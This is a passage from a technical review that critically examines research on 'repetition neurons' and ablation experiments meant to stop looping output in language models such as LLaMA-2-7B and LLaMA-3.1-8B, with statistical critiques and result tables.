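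The high perplexity also weakens the amplification result. If a model can barely predict ordinary English, its loops might be a symptom of that damage. Loops would be more convincing evidence if they appeared when only a few neurons were amplified, while perplexity was still close to normal and amplifying random neurons had little effect.

Low perplexity on encyclopedia articles after ablation doesn't rule out damage either, because these articles seldom require a model to copy a long passage word for word. An ablated model could do well on them and still fail when a user asks it to repeat a list or quote a document.

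### Do these neurons cause 30% of the problem?

The experiment doesn't support Hiraoka and Inui's claim that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. They infer this share from the drops of 25% and 35%, and they ask what causes the other 70%.

One problem is the size of the sample. If 25 of 100 texts stop looping, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 34%. For 35 of 100, it runs from 26% to 45%. These are Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends for small samples. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of texts and z = 1.96, the limits are:

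(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Even these intervals are too optimistic, because both percentages are the highest results across different numbers of neurons, and the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it would on a second try. For the 35%, Hiraoka and Inui also tried ten window lengths and a dozen dataset sizes, and they don't mention confirming the best setting on new texts.

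The drop must also exceed the drop from ablating random neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures how much a task depends on a set of components by subtracting the accuracy after ablating the set from the accuracy after ablating a random set of the same size, then dividing by the original accuracy. By the same calculation, if 90 of 100 looping texts still looped after random ablation (an invented number) and 75 after ablating repetition neurons, the specific effect would be 15%, rather than the uncorrected 25%. The margin would be about 10 percentage points on either side if the two counts are treated as independent samples. Hiraoka and Inui show the random results only as curves, without stating the numbers.

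But even a precise, corrected drop in repetition would not measure the share of the causes that these neurons account for. Ablation can miss causes that duplicate each other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares such causes to two rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. If either rock had missed, the other would still have broken the bottle, so neither seems to be the cause.

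The opposite can happen if a loop needs both the induction heads and the repetition neurons. Ablating either group would then stop the loop, so each would seem to account for 100% of the problem. These percentages needn't add up to 100%, so the remaining 70% needn't come from something else.

Mueller adds that causes in a neural network usually add up, rather than each being enough alone. However, greedy decoding turns even additive causes into all-or-nothing outcomes. Suppose the repeated token scores 10.0 at the onset and the best alternative scores 9.5. If ablating a group of neurons lowers the repeated token's score by 0.4, the loop continues and the group seems to have no effect, but if it lowers the score by 0.6, the loop ends and the group seems fully responsible. The number of looping texts thus depends heavily on how close the alternatives' scores were to the repeated token's.

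Measuring the change in the repeated token's probability would show partial effects that this count misses. These effects can matter a lot under sampling, because even a slightly lower probability per token makes a long loop much less likely.

The drop could also understate the role of these neurons, because other parts of the model may offset the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Many of the later neurons they tested counteracted these core neurons, even in the unmodified model. Weakening the core signal reduced this opposition, and a strong enough intervention turned it into support. In Gemma-2-9B, one such neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9.

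Some neurons might similarly counteract loops, such as the entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, which makes the model less certain about repeated text. If ablating repetition neurons weakens the signal that the entropy neuron responds to, the entropy neuron would suppress copying less, which would cancel part of the ablation's benefit.

The drop may also be small because different texts depend on different neurons. Li and Subramani identified the most important 10% of MLP neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task, in models that included Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the median case, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of the set for a single example. If loops are like these tasks, one list of neurons averaged over 1,000 texts will miss many of the neurons that matter in any particular text.

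In small models, ablating the top-ranked repetition neurons at the onset of repetition stopped up to a quarter of the loops, or about a third with tuned settings. Ablating random neurons stopped fewer. Ablating the top-ranked neurons had an even weaker effect in the larger Gemma-7B.

### Is zero the right replacement value?

When a neuron's activation is set to zero, later layers still receive a value from it, and that value may be one they rarely receive. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input, while spoofing adds misleading information by making the model treat the input as a different one or as something it has never encountered.

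To separate these effects, the researchers searched for the constant value that did the least harm to GPT-2 Small on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, this constant did only 11.1% as much harm as setting it to zero, so nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero was spoofing. If the same holds for repetition neurons, ablation may stop some loops by confusing the model rather than by removing a signal to repeat. However, this test covered whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and single neurons may behave differently.

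Other results are more favourable to setting neurons to zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which had predicted the next token with 60.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.0% when they set the neurons to zero, 49.7% when they set each to its mean, and 51.3% when they set each to its most common value. These results are close because most of the neurons have activations centred on zero. Using values taken from random inputs did much worse, reducing accuracy to 27% or less.

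They avoided MLP neurons because the activation function makes positive values more common. Zero is a natural resting value for an MLP neuron that is usually inactive, but not for one that is always active.

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for their interventions makes this difference measurable. Applied to repetition, it puts a neuron's average activation after the onset at +1 and its average before the onset at −1. Any replacement value v then has the position

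λ = 2(m − v) / (a_n − ā_n)

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. For the two invented neurons that ranked highest in the earlier example, setting the activation to zero gives very different results:

| Neuron | Mean before the onset | Mean after the onset | Position of zero on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| B | 7.5 | 8.5 | −16 |

Setting neuron A to zero mostly undoes the increase that came with repetition, because its normal activation is close to zero. Setting neuron B to zero lowers its activation by 8.5, although repetition had raised it by only 1.0. If the model then stops repeating itself, the cause might be the loss of whatever B normally does.

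One could instead set each neuron to its own average from before the onset, which Hiraoka and Inui had already calculated for the ranking. This would undo the increase but keep the neuron's usual activity. If it stopped as many loops as setting the neurons to zero does, the increase would be the likely cause of the loops. Hiraoka and Inui also suggest changing the activations gradually, which would show whether loops become steadily rarer as the neurons return to their normal level or only once the neurons fall well below it.

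## Five repetition neurons in machine translation with LLaMA-2

In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to switch off a handful of neurons to stop LLaMA-2-7B from repeating itself when it translates. They ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the repeated words. Hiraoka and Inui, who later took the term "repetition neurons" from this paper, ranked neurons by how much more active they became during repetition, and tested their effect on the text afterwards.

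Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, so this is an early result on a model that is now old, but the error has persisted. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that 60% to 80% of the hallucinated translations in its test set were repetitive.

### Translations that run to the token limit

Each prompt contained one example translation, followed by the sentence to translate. The model generated text until it produced a line break or reached 400 tokens. Wang and colleagues counted a translation as a repetition error if it reached the token limit with a substring still repeating.

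These errors occurred in only 0.18% to 1.46% of translations, depending on the languages, but they ruined those translations. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. From Chinese into English, looping translations scored 2.1, while translations without errors scored 19.1.

The researchers had LLaMA-2 translate between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions. They used sentences from the 2022 edition of WMT, a yearly translation competition, to find the neurons, and sentences from the 2023 edition to test them.

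### Scoring a neuron by its effect

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the score in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to find neurons that help the fill-in-the-blank model BERT recall facts, such as the capital of Ireland. The score relies on integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to explain a network's predictions.

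Suppose a neuron has activation w, and let f(v) be the probability of the repeated text if the neuron's activation were v instead. The method raises the activation from 0 to w in small steps, measures the slope f′ at each step, and adds up the results:

A_n = w · ∫₀¹ f′(αw) dα ≈ (w/20) · Σ f′(kw/20), with k running from 1 to 20

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral version equals f(w) − f(0), which is how much the probability falls when the neuron's activation is set to zero. The score therefore predicts the effect of the ablation that Wang and colleagues later performed.

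Activation times gradient takes less compute than integrated gradients, but it uses only the slope at w. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can fail with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so this score is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients give the right answer, 1. The same problem can arise in a repetition loop, because the probability of a repeated token flattens out as it approaches 1.

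LLaMA-2-7B has 352,256 MLP neurons, and taking 20 steps for each one separately would be slower than zeroing each in turn. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together is faster, because one backward pass then gives a slope for every neuron. With this method, the scores in a layer add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, but a single neuron's score only estimates the effect of zeroing that neuron.

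Another complication is that the formula has one activation per neuron, but a repeated passage usually has several tokens, and the neuron has a different activation at each one.

### Why a second score is needed

If a translation keeps repeating "in the city of Berlin", a neuron that makes "Berlin" more likely after "the city of" will get a high score for the repeated phrase. But the same neuron also helped the model write the phrase correctly the first time, so switching it off could damage ordinary translations.

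Wang and colleagues therefore scored every neuron twice on each looping translation. If u is the repeated unit, the two scores use these probabilities for f:

- repetition score: p(u | prompt, earlier text, u), the probability of u when it has already appeared once
- comparison score: p(u | prompt, earlier text), the probability of u at its first, normal appearance

They averaged each score over the looping translations and listed the top 300 neurons for each. They removed from the repetition list every neuron that was also on the comparison list, and kept the five remaining neurons with the highest repetition scores.

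The hard cut-off at 300 can give odd results, as these invented scores show:

| Neuron | Repetition score (rank) | Comparison score (rank) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.04 (3) | 0.05 (2) | removed |
| Q | 0.03 (5) | 0.0001 (9,000) | kept |
| R | 0.10 (1) | 0.002 (280) | removed |

Removing P makes sense because it matters as much to normal text as to repetition. But the method also removes R, which has the largest effect on repetition, fifty times its effect on the first appearance. Ranking neurons by the difference between the two scores would keep R.

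The comparison could also exclude neurons that copy text in general. Translation often requires copying names and numbers from the source sentence, so these neurons might score highly at the first appearance too.

### Keeping the neurons that all languages share

Switching off these five neurons had little effect in some translation directions, so Wang and colleagues refined the selection. They reasoned that the neurons responsible for repetition should not depend on the languages. They ranked neurons separately for each direction and kept only those that appeared on every list. Dai and colleagues had similarly kept neurons shared by many differently worded prompts about the same fact.

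Five neurons passed: neuron 1392 in layer 7, neuron 4531 in layer 8, neuron 1648 in layer 10, neuron 6642 in layer 15 and neuron 5077 in layer 16. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

The overlap is not a coincidence, since three random lists of 300 neurons each would share only about 0.0002 neurons on average. But a neuron that affects almost any text would also appear on every list, so the overlap does not prove that the five are specific to repetition.

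None of the five neurons is near the last layer, where Hiraoka and Inui found the most repetition neurons in their models. The filter may explain this, because neurons in the last layer can only change the scores of tokens directly, and one that promotes certain German words would not contribute to a loop in Chinese. Dai and colleagues scored neurons in nearly the same way and found most of theirs in the top layers of BERT, but their prompts for a given fact all had the same answer word. If this explanation is right, the filter removes last-layer neurons that matter for loops in one language.

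### How many loops disappeared

The published results are percentage changes in the repetition rate. The test-set sizes allow us to turn them into numbers of looping translations:

| Direction | Translations | Loops before | Basic selection off | Shared neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 11,856 | 41 or 42 | 38 (−8.57%) | 31 (−25.71%) |
| English to Chinese | 12,444 | 182 | 174 (−4.11%) | 147 (−19.18%) |
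| English to German | 3,342 | 47 | 34 (−27.66%) | 34 (−27.66%) |
| German to English | 2,745 | 5 | not tested | 3 (−38.89%) |

The largest percentage, for German to English, amounts to two translations. For Chinese to English, switching off the neurons from the basic selection removed three or four loops, and switching off the shared neurons removed ten or eleven. Across all four directions, switching off the shared neurons reduced loops from about 276 to 215, or by 22%.

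Even these counts overstate the evidence, because the test set contains each source sentence five or six times, with a different example translation in the prompt each time. The five German-to-English loops could all come from one sentence, and the 47 English-to-German loops could come from as few as eight sentences.

Wang and colleagues translated the whole test set again, so new loops counted against the edit. In this respect, their test is better than Hiraoka and Inui's, which used only texts that already looped.

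They did not switch off random neurons for comparison, though they ran such a control for attention heads. Suppose an edit had no real tendency to stop loops but changed the outcome of 60 translations, each as likely to start looping as to stop. The number of loops would typically rise or fall by about 8. A change of that size would account for the whole effect of the basic selection between English and Chinese, but not for the 35 loops that disappeared when the shared neurons were switched off.

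The number of loops rose in two of their other experiments. Doubling the activations of five neurons that help with translation in general raised it from 182 to 192 for English to Chinese. Adding to the residual stream a vector meant to improve translation raised it almost sixfold, to about 242, for Chinese to English. Disturbing the model therefore seems more likely to add loops than to remove them, which makes the consistent fall with the shared neurons somewhat more convincing.

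Translation quality hardly changed when the shared neurons were turned off. BLEU rose by 0.51% for Chinese-to-English, 0.35% for English-to-German and 0.74% for German-to-English. Large gains were impossible, since Chinese-to-English BLEU was 18.87 for all translations and 19.06 for those without errors.

Training the model can remove more loops than switching off the shared neurons, but less reliably. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced English-to-German loops from 47 to 12, but it slightly increased Chinese-to-English loops and lowered German-to-English BLEU by 9.47%. Switching off the neurons was the only method compared that reduced repetition in all four translation directions.

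### Discrepancies in the paper

It is unclear which neurons produced these results. The appendix lists five shared neurons, but the calculation of computing requirements refers to 31. The number of shared neurons depends on how much the lists overlap, so both figures could come from real versions of the method. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

The German-to-English result is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues found no repetition errors in the sentences they used to select neurons for this direction, and its entries in the detailed results are blank, yet the overall results show a reduction of 38.89%. They may have applied the neurons they found in the other three directions, which would make this a small test of transfer to a new direction. It would also mean that "all language settings" covers at most three directions.

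The selection depends heavily on a few sentences, as the missing errors show. At the test-set rate, the 9,920 German-to-English translations used for selection should have contained about 18 loops. By the same estimate, the Chinese-to-English ranking is based on only about 40 loops.

For English to Chinese, the overall results give a BLEU change of −0.23%, but the detailed results give +0.01%. The detailed results also list −0.23% as the change in COMET, another measure of translation quality, so the number probably ended up in the wrong column.

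### Other prompts and other abilities

The strongest evidence for the shared neurons comes from prompts not used to select them. Wang and colleagues rewrote the English-to-Chinese prompt in five ways, for example as a question. The edit reduced repetition by 47% to 61%. If each test used the full set of 12,444 translations, the edit removed 82 to 96 loops per prompt.

With the original prompt, the same edit removed only 35. Strangely, the edit worked more than twice as well on unfamiliar prompts as on the one used to design it, and the paper does not explain why. The two experiments may have used different sets of neurons, perhaps five in one and 31 in the other. A random control would be especially useful, because loops under the new prompts may just be easier to disturb.

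The researchers also checked five general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original model | Shared neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.93% | 46.13% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.97% | 38.98% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 18.60% | 18.62% |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 32.67% | 32.54% |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.59% | 56.59% |

The differences are negligible, as they should be after changing so few neurons. But these benchmarks, like perplexity on Wikipedia articles, would not detect damage to useful copying.

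The program took 0.044 seconds per token with the edit and 0.036 without it. Setting the neurons' output weights to zero in the stored model would have the same effect without the slowdown.

### One list of neurons for every loop?

Wang and colleagues also selected neurons separately for each looping translation. In Chinese-to-English translation, neurons chosen for their effect on the whole repeated passage removed 29% of the loops, while those chosen for their effect on only its first token removed 61%. The researchers conclude that the method is good at changing a single token but not a longer stretch of text, and that changing one repeated token is usually enough to prevent the loop.

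This selection used the same translations as the test, so it was bound to look better than a single list for all texts. Still, the gap suggests that different loops depend on different neurons, as Li and Subramani found for the neurons behind other tasks. This interpretation also fits Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which replacing two tokens at the onset ended most loops.

Suppressing a neuron with a high attribution score may not change a model's output. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. In BERT, they traced the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" to two neurons. Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word was most probable. Similarly, suppression can lower a repeated token's probability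 while greedy decoding still selects it. Wang and colleagues cite this work as a possible explanation for their unstable results in the larger LLaMA-2-13B.

### Attribution compared with activation difference

Dai and colleagues compared attribution with a simpler method that ranks neurons by activation. Both methods selected about four neurons per fact. Setting the neurons chosen by attribution to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for those chosen by activation. Doubling the activations of the neurons chosen by attribution raised the probability by 31.17%, while doubling those of the neurons chosen by activation lowered it by 1.27%.

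Many of the neurons chosen by activation were active on everything. Two unrelated facts shared an average of 1.92 neurons chosen by activation, but only 0.09 chosen by attribution.

This comparison is weaker evidence against Hiraoka and Inui's method than it appears. They ranked neurons by how much their activation changed when repetition began, which excludes neurons that are equally active all the time. Attribution also had an advantage because its score estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron, which is what the test measured.

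Attribution solves several problems with the activation difference. It takes the neuron's output weights into account, so a large activation that barely affects the output gets a low score. It also has the right sign, so the entropy neuron that made GPT-2 Small less certain about repeated text would get a negative score even though its activation rose. As with ablation, it does not matter whether "activation" means the gate output or the gated product.

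A neuron's effect can also change while its gate output stays the same, and attribution can detect this. For example, if the neuron's up value rises when the text repeats, the neuron may start to promote the repeated token.

However, attribution can miss neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons promote the same repeated token, which has a probability of 0.99 when both are on and 0.98 when either one is off. Attribution that varies one neuron at a time would give each a score of only 0.01, even if switching off both would end the loop. The activation difference would identify both neurons if they became more active when the repetition began.

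Attribution scores also depend on the text used to compute them. Wang and colleagues used only the second appearance of the repeated unit, so their ranking could miss neurons that matter later in a loop, or in the near-repetition that often leads into one. The activation difference with a window of 30 tokens covers more of the loop, and it takes less compute because it needs no gradients.

Hiraoka and Inui did not study LLaMA-2-7B, so it is unclear whether the two methods would select the same neurons. An easy way to find out would be to calculate the activation differences of the five published neurons on a set of looping translations.

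## Ablating early, middle and late layers separately in LLaMA-3.1-8B

Hiraoka and Inui found peaks of repetition neurons in the middle and last layers, but they ablated both groups together. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui ablated neurons in one part of the network at a time. They hoped to stop loops without harming in-context learning, which also relies on recognising repeated patterns. They recommend ablating only neurons in the middle layers because this does little harm, but they do not report how many loops it stops.

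### Dividing the model by depth

The researchers mainly used LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 458,752 MLP neurons. They ranked the neurons by activation difference and defined a layer's depth as its number divided by 32. The early segment covers depths from 0 to 0.2, the middle segment from 0.4 to 0.6, and the late segment from 0.8 to 1.0. In each test, they set the activations of the top-ranked neurons in one segment to zero. The main results are for 250 neurons, about 0.05% of the model's total.

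The middle segment runs from layer 13 to layer 19, and the late segment starts at layer 26. The late segment covers only depths below 1, so whether it includes the last layer depends on how the layers were numbered. If numbering started at 0, the last layer is layer 31, with a depth of 0.97, and is included, but if numbering started at 1, its depth is exactly 1 and it is excluded. Most software counts from 0, so the last layer was probably included. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the numbering, because the last layer held the most repetition neurons in the smaller models.

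Doan and colleagues did not test the 12 layers between the early, middle and late segments. Three of the five translation neurons that Wang, Li and colleagues listed are at these depths in LLaMA-2-7B, which also has 32 layers. The other two would be in the middle segment. Some useful neurons may therefore be just before the segment that Doan and colleagues recommend.

Ablating 250 neurons in each segment does not make the interventions equally strong. The highest-ranked neurons are mostly in the deep layers, so the top 250 in the middle segment generally rank lower overall than the top 250 in the late segment. The middle-segment neurons' activations rise less when repetition begins, and zeroing these neurons may change the residual stream less.

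### The effect on loops

For the looping test, Doan and colleagues repeated Hiraoka and Inui's procedure with 100 new looping texts. Ablating neurons in the late segment reduced repetition by up to 40%. If this means 40 of the 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 50%. The 40% figure is also the best of several results, so it is probably too high. Hiraoka and Inui's best result, from ablating neurons in all layers of a smaller model, was 35%.

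Ablating neurons in the middle segment also reduced repetition. Doan and colleagues call the reduction substantial in their conclusion, but they give no number for it in the text. They support the recommendation with a plot about attention heads, which has no results for middle-layer neurons, so the citation is probably a mistake. They describe the effect of ablating the early segment as negligible.

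They also don't say in the text how many loops ended when they ablated random neurons. In the same experiment, removing random attention heads reduced repetition somewhat, so removing random neurons might too. Without that number, it is unclear how much of the reduction in either segment is specific to repetition neurons.

A sample of 100 texts could reveal a moderate effect specific to repetition neurons if the interventions were compared text by text. As an invented example, suppose that ablating middle-layer repetition neurons ends 20 loops and ablating random neurons in the same layers ends 10. If we treat these as separate samples, the difference of 10 has a margin of error of about 10. But both interventions apply to the same texts, so we can compare only the texts where the outcomes differ. If 15 loops end only when the repetition neurons are ablated and 5 end only when the random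 neurons are, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

### What late ablation does to in-context learning

To test in-context learning, Doan and colleagues used five artificial tasks in which the model must distinguish items that follow a pattern from items that do not. In the simplest task, the prompt lists sequences such as "Y K Y K" and "X K X K" with the label "Foo", and sequences such as "I Y P X" with the label "Bar". The prompt ends with a new sequence, such as "U Z U Z", and the model's next token counts as its answer. The labels are arbitrary, so the model must infer from the examples that alternating letters get "Foo".

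The other two letter tasks use sequences that end in three identical letters ("V D D D") and sequences that read the same in both directions ("X B V B X"). In the two word tasks, the pattern is a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") or a vegetable followed by a vehicle ("pumpkin scooter"). The items without a pattern are random letters or pairs of words from other categories.

Doan and colleagues measured recall, the share of items in a class that the model labels correctly, and averaged it over three runs. The table gives the changes in recall with 250 neurons ablated and ten examples in the prompt. Each task has equal numbers of pattern and non-pattern items, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes for the two classes.

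| Task | Middle: pattern recall | Middle: non-pattern recall | Middle: accuracy | Late: pattern recall | Late: non-pattern recall | Late: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | −0.04 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.43 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Three identical letters | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.56 | +0.25 | −0.16 |
| Same in both directions | −0.07 | +0.07 | 0.00 | −0.68 | +0.43 | −0.13 |
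| Fruit, animal | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.38 | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Vegetable, vehicle | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.59 | +0.21 | −0.19 |

Late ablation reduced pattern recall by 0.38 to 0.68, while middle ablation reduced it by only 0.02 to 0.07. The middle drop is probably real, since it appeared in all five tasks with both five and ten examples, but middle ablation had almost no effect on accuracy. Early ablation changed pattern recall by less than 0.02 with ten examples.

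Pattern recall hardly changed when Doan and colleagues removed random neurons together with random attention heads. This is some evidence that the effect is specific to repetition neurons, although removing random components was probably a milder disturbance.

Recall on non-pattern items can rise because the model answers "Bar" more often. A model that always answered "Bar" would have a recall of 1 on non-pattern items and 0 on pattern items, even though it couldn't tell them apart. As an invented example, if the unmodified model labels 95% of palindromic sequences and 50% of random ones correctly, the measured changes would bring these figures to 27% and about 93%. Overall accuracy would fall from 72.5% to about 60%, despite the large improvement on random sequences.

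The unmodified model often failed to answer "Bar" on this task, and probably answered "Foo" too readily. Late ablation raised its recall on random sequences by 0.43, and recall cannot exceed 1, so recall must have been 0.57 or lower before ablation.

Doan and colleagues suggest that the ablation makes the model less biased towards detecting repetition, and therefore better at distinguishing items that have no pattern. The data fit a change in bias, but overall accuracy fell in all five tasks, so the ablation did not make the model better at telling the two classes apart.

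It is also unclear whether the late neurons help the model recognise the pattern or help it write "Foo", because pattern items are labelled "Foo" in every example prompt that Doan and colleagues print. If the labels were swapped and ablating the late neurons still lowered recall for pattern items, the ablation would be impairing the model's ability to recognise the pattern rather than its ability to write "Foo".

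The word tasks suggest that the late neurons do more than detect repeated letters. Late ablation lowered pattern recall by 0.38 on the "grape shark" task, even though "grape shark" contains no repeated word. Perhaps the neurons help the model copy the label that followed earlier items of the same kind. They would also help it copy earlier text in a loop, so the same neurons could matter for both.

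Removing neurons that promote copying can improve in-context learning. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) describes a bias in which models copy answers from the examples instead of learning the underlying rule. Ali and colleagues used integrated gradients on an artificial task to find neurons that promote copying over generalising. Pruning these neurons improved performance on a wide range of in-context learning tasks. Doan and colleagues chose neurons by activation difference, which does not distinguish useful copying from harmful copying, and this may partly explain the damage from late ablation.

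### Sentiment and translation

Doan and colleagues also tested how well LLaMA-3.1-8B labels 1,000 film-review excerpts from SST-2, a standard test, as positive or negative. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

| Neurons ablated | F1 without examples | F1 with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.889 |
| 250 middle repetition neurons | 0.890 | 0.896 |
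| 250 random middle neurons | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| 250 late repetition neurons | 0.894 | 0.857 |
| 250 random late neurons | 0.893 | 0.901 |

The only clear drop came from ablating late-layer repetition neurons with five examples in the prompt. The score fell to 0.857, which is 0.032 below the unmodified model and 0.044 below the random control. The other five-example scores, including those for early-layer neurons, ranged from 0.882 to 0.901, so the drop is unlikely to be noise. The ablated model scored higher without the examples, so they seem to have interfered with its performance.

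However, the unmodified model scored no higher on SST-2 with five examples than with none. It could already classify the reviews without examples, so the good result for middle ablation shows that the model can still recognise sentiment but adds little evidence about in-context learning.

Translation shows a much larger difference between the segments. Doan and colleagues used 1,050 samples from the 2019 edition of WMT, with translation from Czech, German and Chinese into English. These are the changes in BLEU after ablating 250 repetition neurons:

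| Segment and prompt | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, no examples | −0.80 | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Middle, five examples | −0.62 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Late, no examples | −12.05 | −6.75 | −5.81 |
| Late, five examples | −4.03 | −3.55 | −8.25 |

Middle-layer ablation never lowered BLEU by as much as one point, while late-layer ablation lowered it by about 4 to 12. Late ablation also lowered scores when the prompt contained no examples, so it impairs more than the ability to learn from examples. Doan and colleagues write that late ablation makes performance collapse entirely, but they do not give the original BLEU scores, which readers would need to judge whether a 12-point loss is that severe.

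The paper reports no random control for translation. Zeroing random late neurons did no harm on SST-2, which makes it less likely that zeroing any 250 neurons in these layers would ruin a translation. But the control is still needed, because a translation contains many tokens and one early mistake can affect everything after it.

Doan and colleagues also report BERTScore inconsistently. This metric uses a language model's internal vectors to compare a translation with a human one. They state that across three models it fell in 17 of 18 experiments with late ablation and in 3 of 18 with middle ablation, but their detailed results show that it fell in 11 and 6. Late ablation still lowered the score more often, but the difference is much smaller.

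### Did the translations become less repetitive?

Doan and colleagues found that middle ablation lowered the translations' Distinct-2 in all six comparisons, though only by 0.003 to 0.005. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs in a text divided by the total number of word pairs, so a text that never repeats a pair scores 1 and a loop scores close to 0. They state that middle ablation reduced harmful repetition, but their results do not show this, since less repetition should have raised Distinct-2.

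With late ablation, Distinct-2 fell by 0.010 to 0.070. In a 31-word translation, which has 30 word pairs, a fall of 0.07 means about two more repeated pairs. Longer texts usually have a lower Distinct-2, so longer translations could explain part of the fall. Still, late ablation reduced loops in the looping test but seems, if anything, to have made ordinary translations more repetitive.

These results are compatible, because the looping test, like Hiraoka and Inui's, could not detect new loops. Counting loops in the translations before and after the ablation would show the net effect, but translations loop so rarely that 1,050 samples would probably be too few.

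### Two accounts of the two peaks

Doan and colleagues first write that their results go against Hiraoka and Inui's detect-and-copy hypothesis, which they call the "two-peak" hypothesis. They argue that the late neurons have the main role in encoding repeated structures, because ablating them damaged pattern recognition far more than ablating the middle neurons did. But in their conclusion, they write that the same experiments reveal a two-peak structure, with detectors in the middle layers and replicators in the final ones.

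The data support only the weaker claims that late repetition neurons matter more than middle ones for these classification and translation tasks, and that ablating either group reduces loops. They do not establish what each group does.

The classification results cannot show whether late neurons detect patterns, because the model also needs its last layers to produce the answer. If the middle layers recognised the pattern perfectly and the late neurons only raised the score of "Foo", ablating the late neurons would still lower pattern recall as much as if they had recognised the pattern themselves.

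The middle layers could still contain detectors too, even though ablating them has a small effect. Doan and colleagues suggest that later layers can largely compensate for the loss during in-context learning. A neuron in the middle segment has at least 12 layers after it, whereas one in the late segment has at most five, so ablation may understate the importance of middle neurons. Other middle-layer neurons, outside the top 250, could carry the same signal.

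One could test this hypothesis with the same neurons and texts. If middle neurons detect repetition and pass the signal on, ablating them during a loop should make the late repetition neurons less active. If the late neurons stay just as active, they must get the signal from elsewhere, such as attention heads. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they base the labels "detector" and "replicator" only on changes in performance, and suggest tracing activations as a next step.

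### Is it better to ablate only the middle layers?

Doan and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that middle ablation is safe for the tasks they tested. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points on the pattern tasks with ten examples, changed sentiment scores by no more than noise, and lowered translation scores by less than one BLEU point. However, the pattern tasks require only a one-word answer, and Doan and colleagues did not test whether the model can still copy a long passage exactly.

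The evidence that ablating the middle-layer repetition neurons is useful is much weaker than the evidence that it is safe. Ablating neurons that do nothing would also be safe, so the recommendation depends on how many more loops this ablation stops than ablating random neurons from the same layers, and the text does not include that number.

Comparing 250 middle neurons with 250 late neurons also favours the middle layers if ablating the late neurons has a stronger effect. A fairer comparison would ablate just enough late neurons to stop as many loops as the 250 middle neurons do, then compare the loss of accuracy. If 50 late neurons were enough and accuracy fell no further, there would be no reason to prefer the middle layers.

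The case against late ablation may also apply only to LLaMA-3.1-8B, since late ablation did far less damage to translation in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, not ablating the top 250 late neurons is well justified. Middle-layer ablation is a reasonable candidate for reducing loops, but researchers first need to publish how many loops it stops and how many new ones it causes.

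## Attention heads and other neurons that respond to repeated text

Only attention moves information between positions in the text, so an MLP neuron cannot compare the current token with earlier ones on its own. Repetition neurons must therefore get their signal from attention heads, either directly or through other MLPs. It is less clear which heads supply the signal, and whether those heads could keep a loop going without the neurons. If they could, that would help explain why most loops survived when Hiraoka and Inui ablated the neurons.

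### Comparing layers

Hiraoka and Inui used the looping texts from Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B to look for two kinds of attention head. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", the next token should be "c". At the last "e", an induction head attends to earlier copies of "c", while what they call a self-finding head attends to earlier copies of "e", the current token. They counted a head as either kind if its total attention to the relevant tokens exceeded 0.5.

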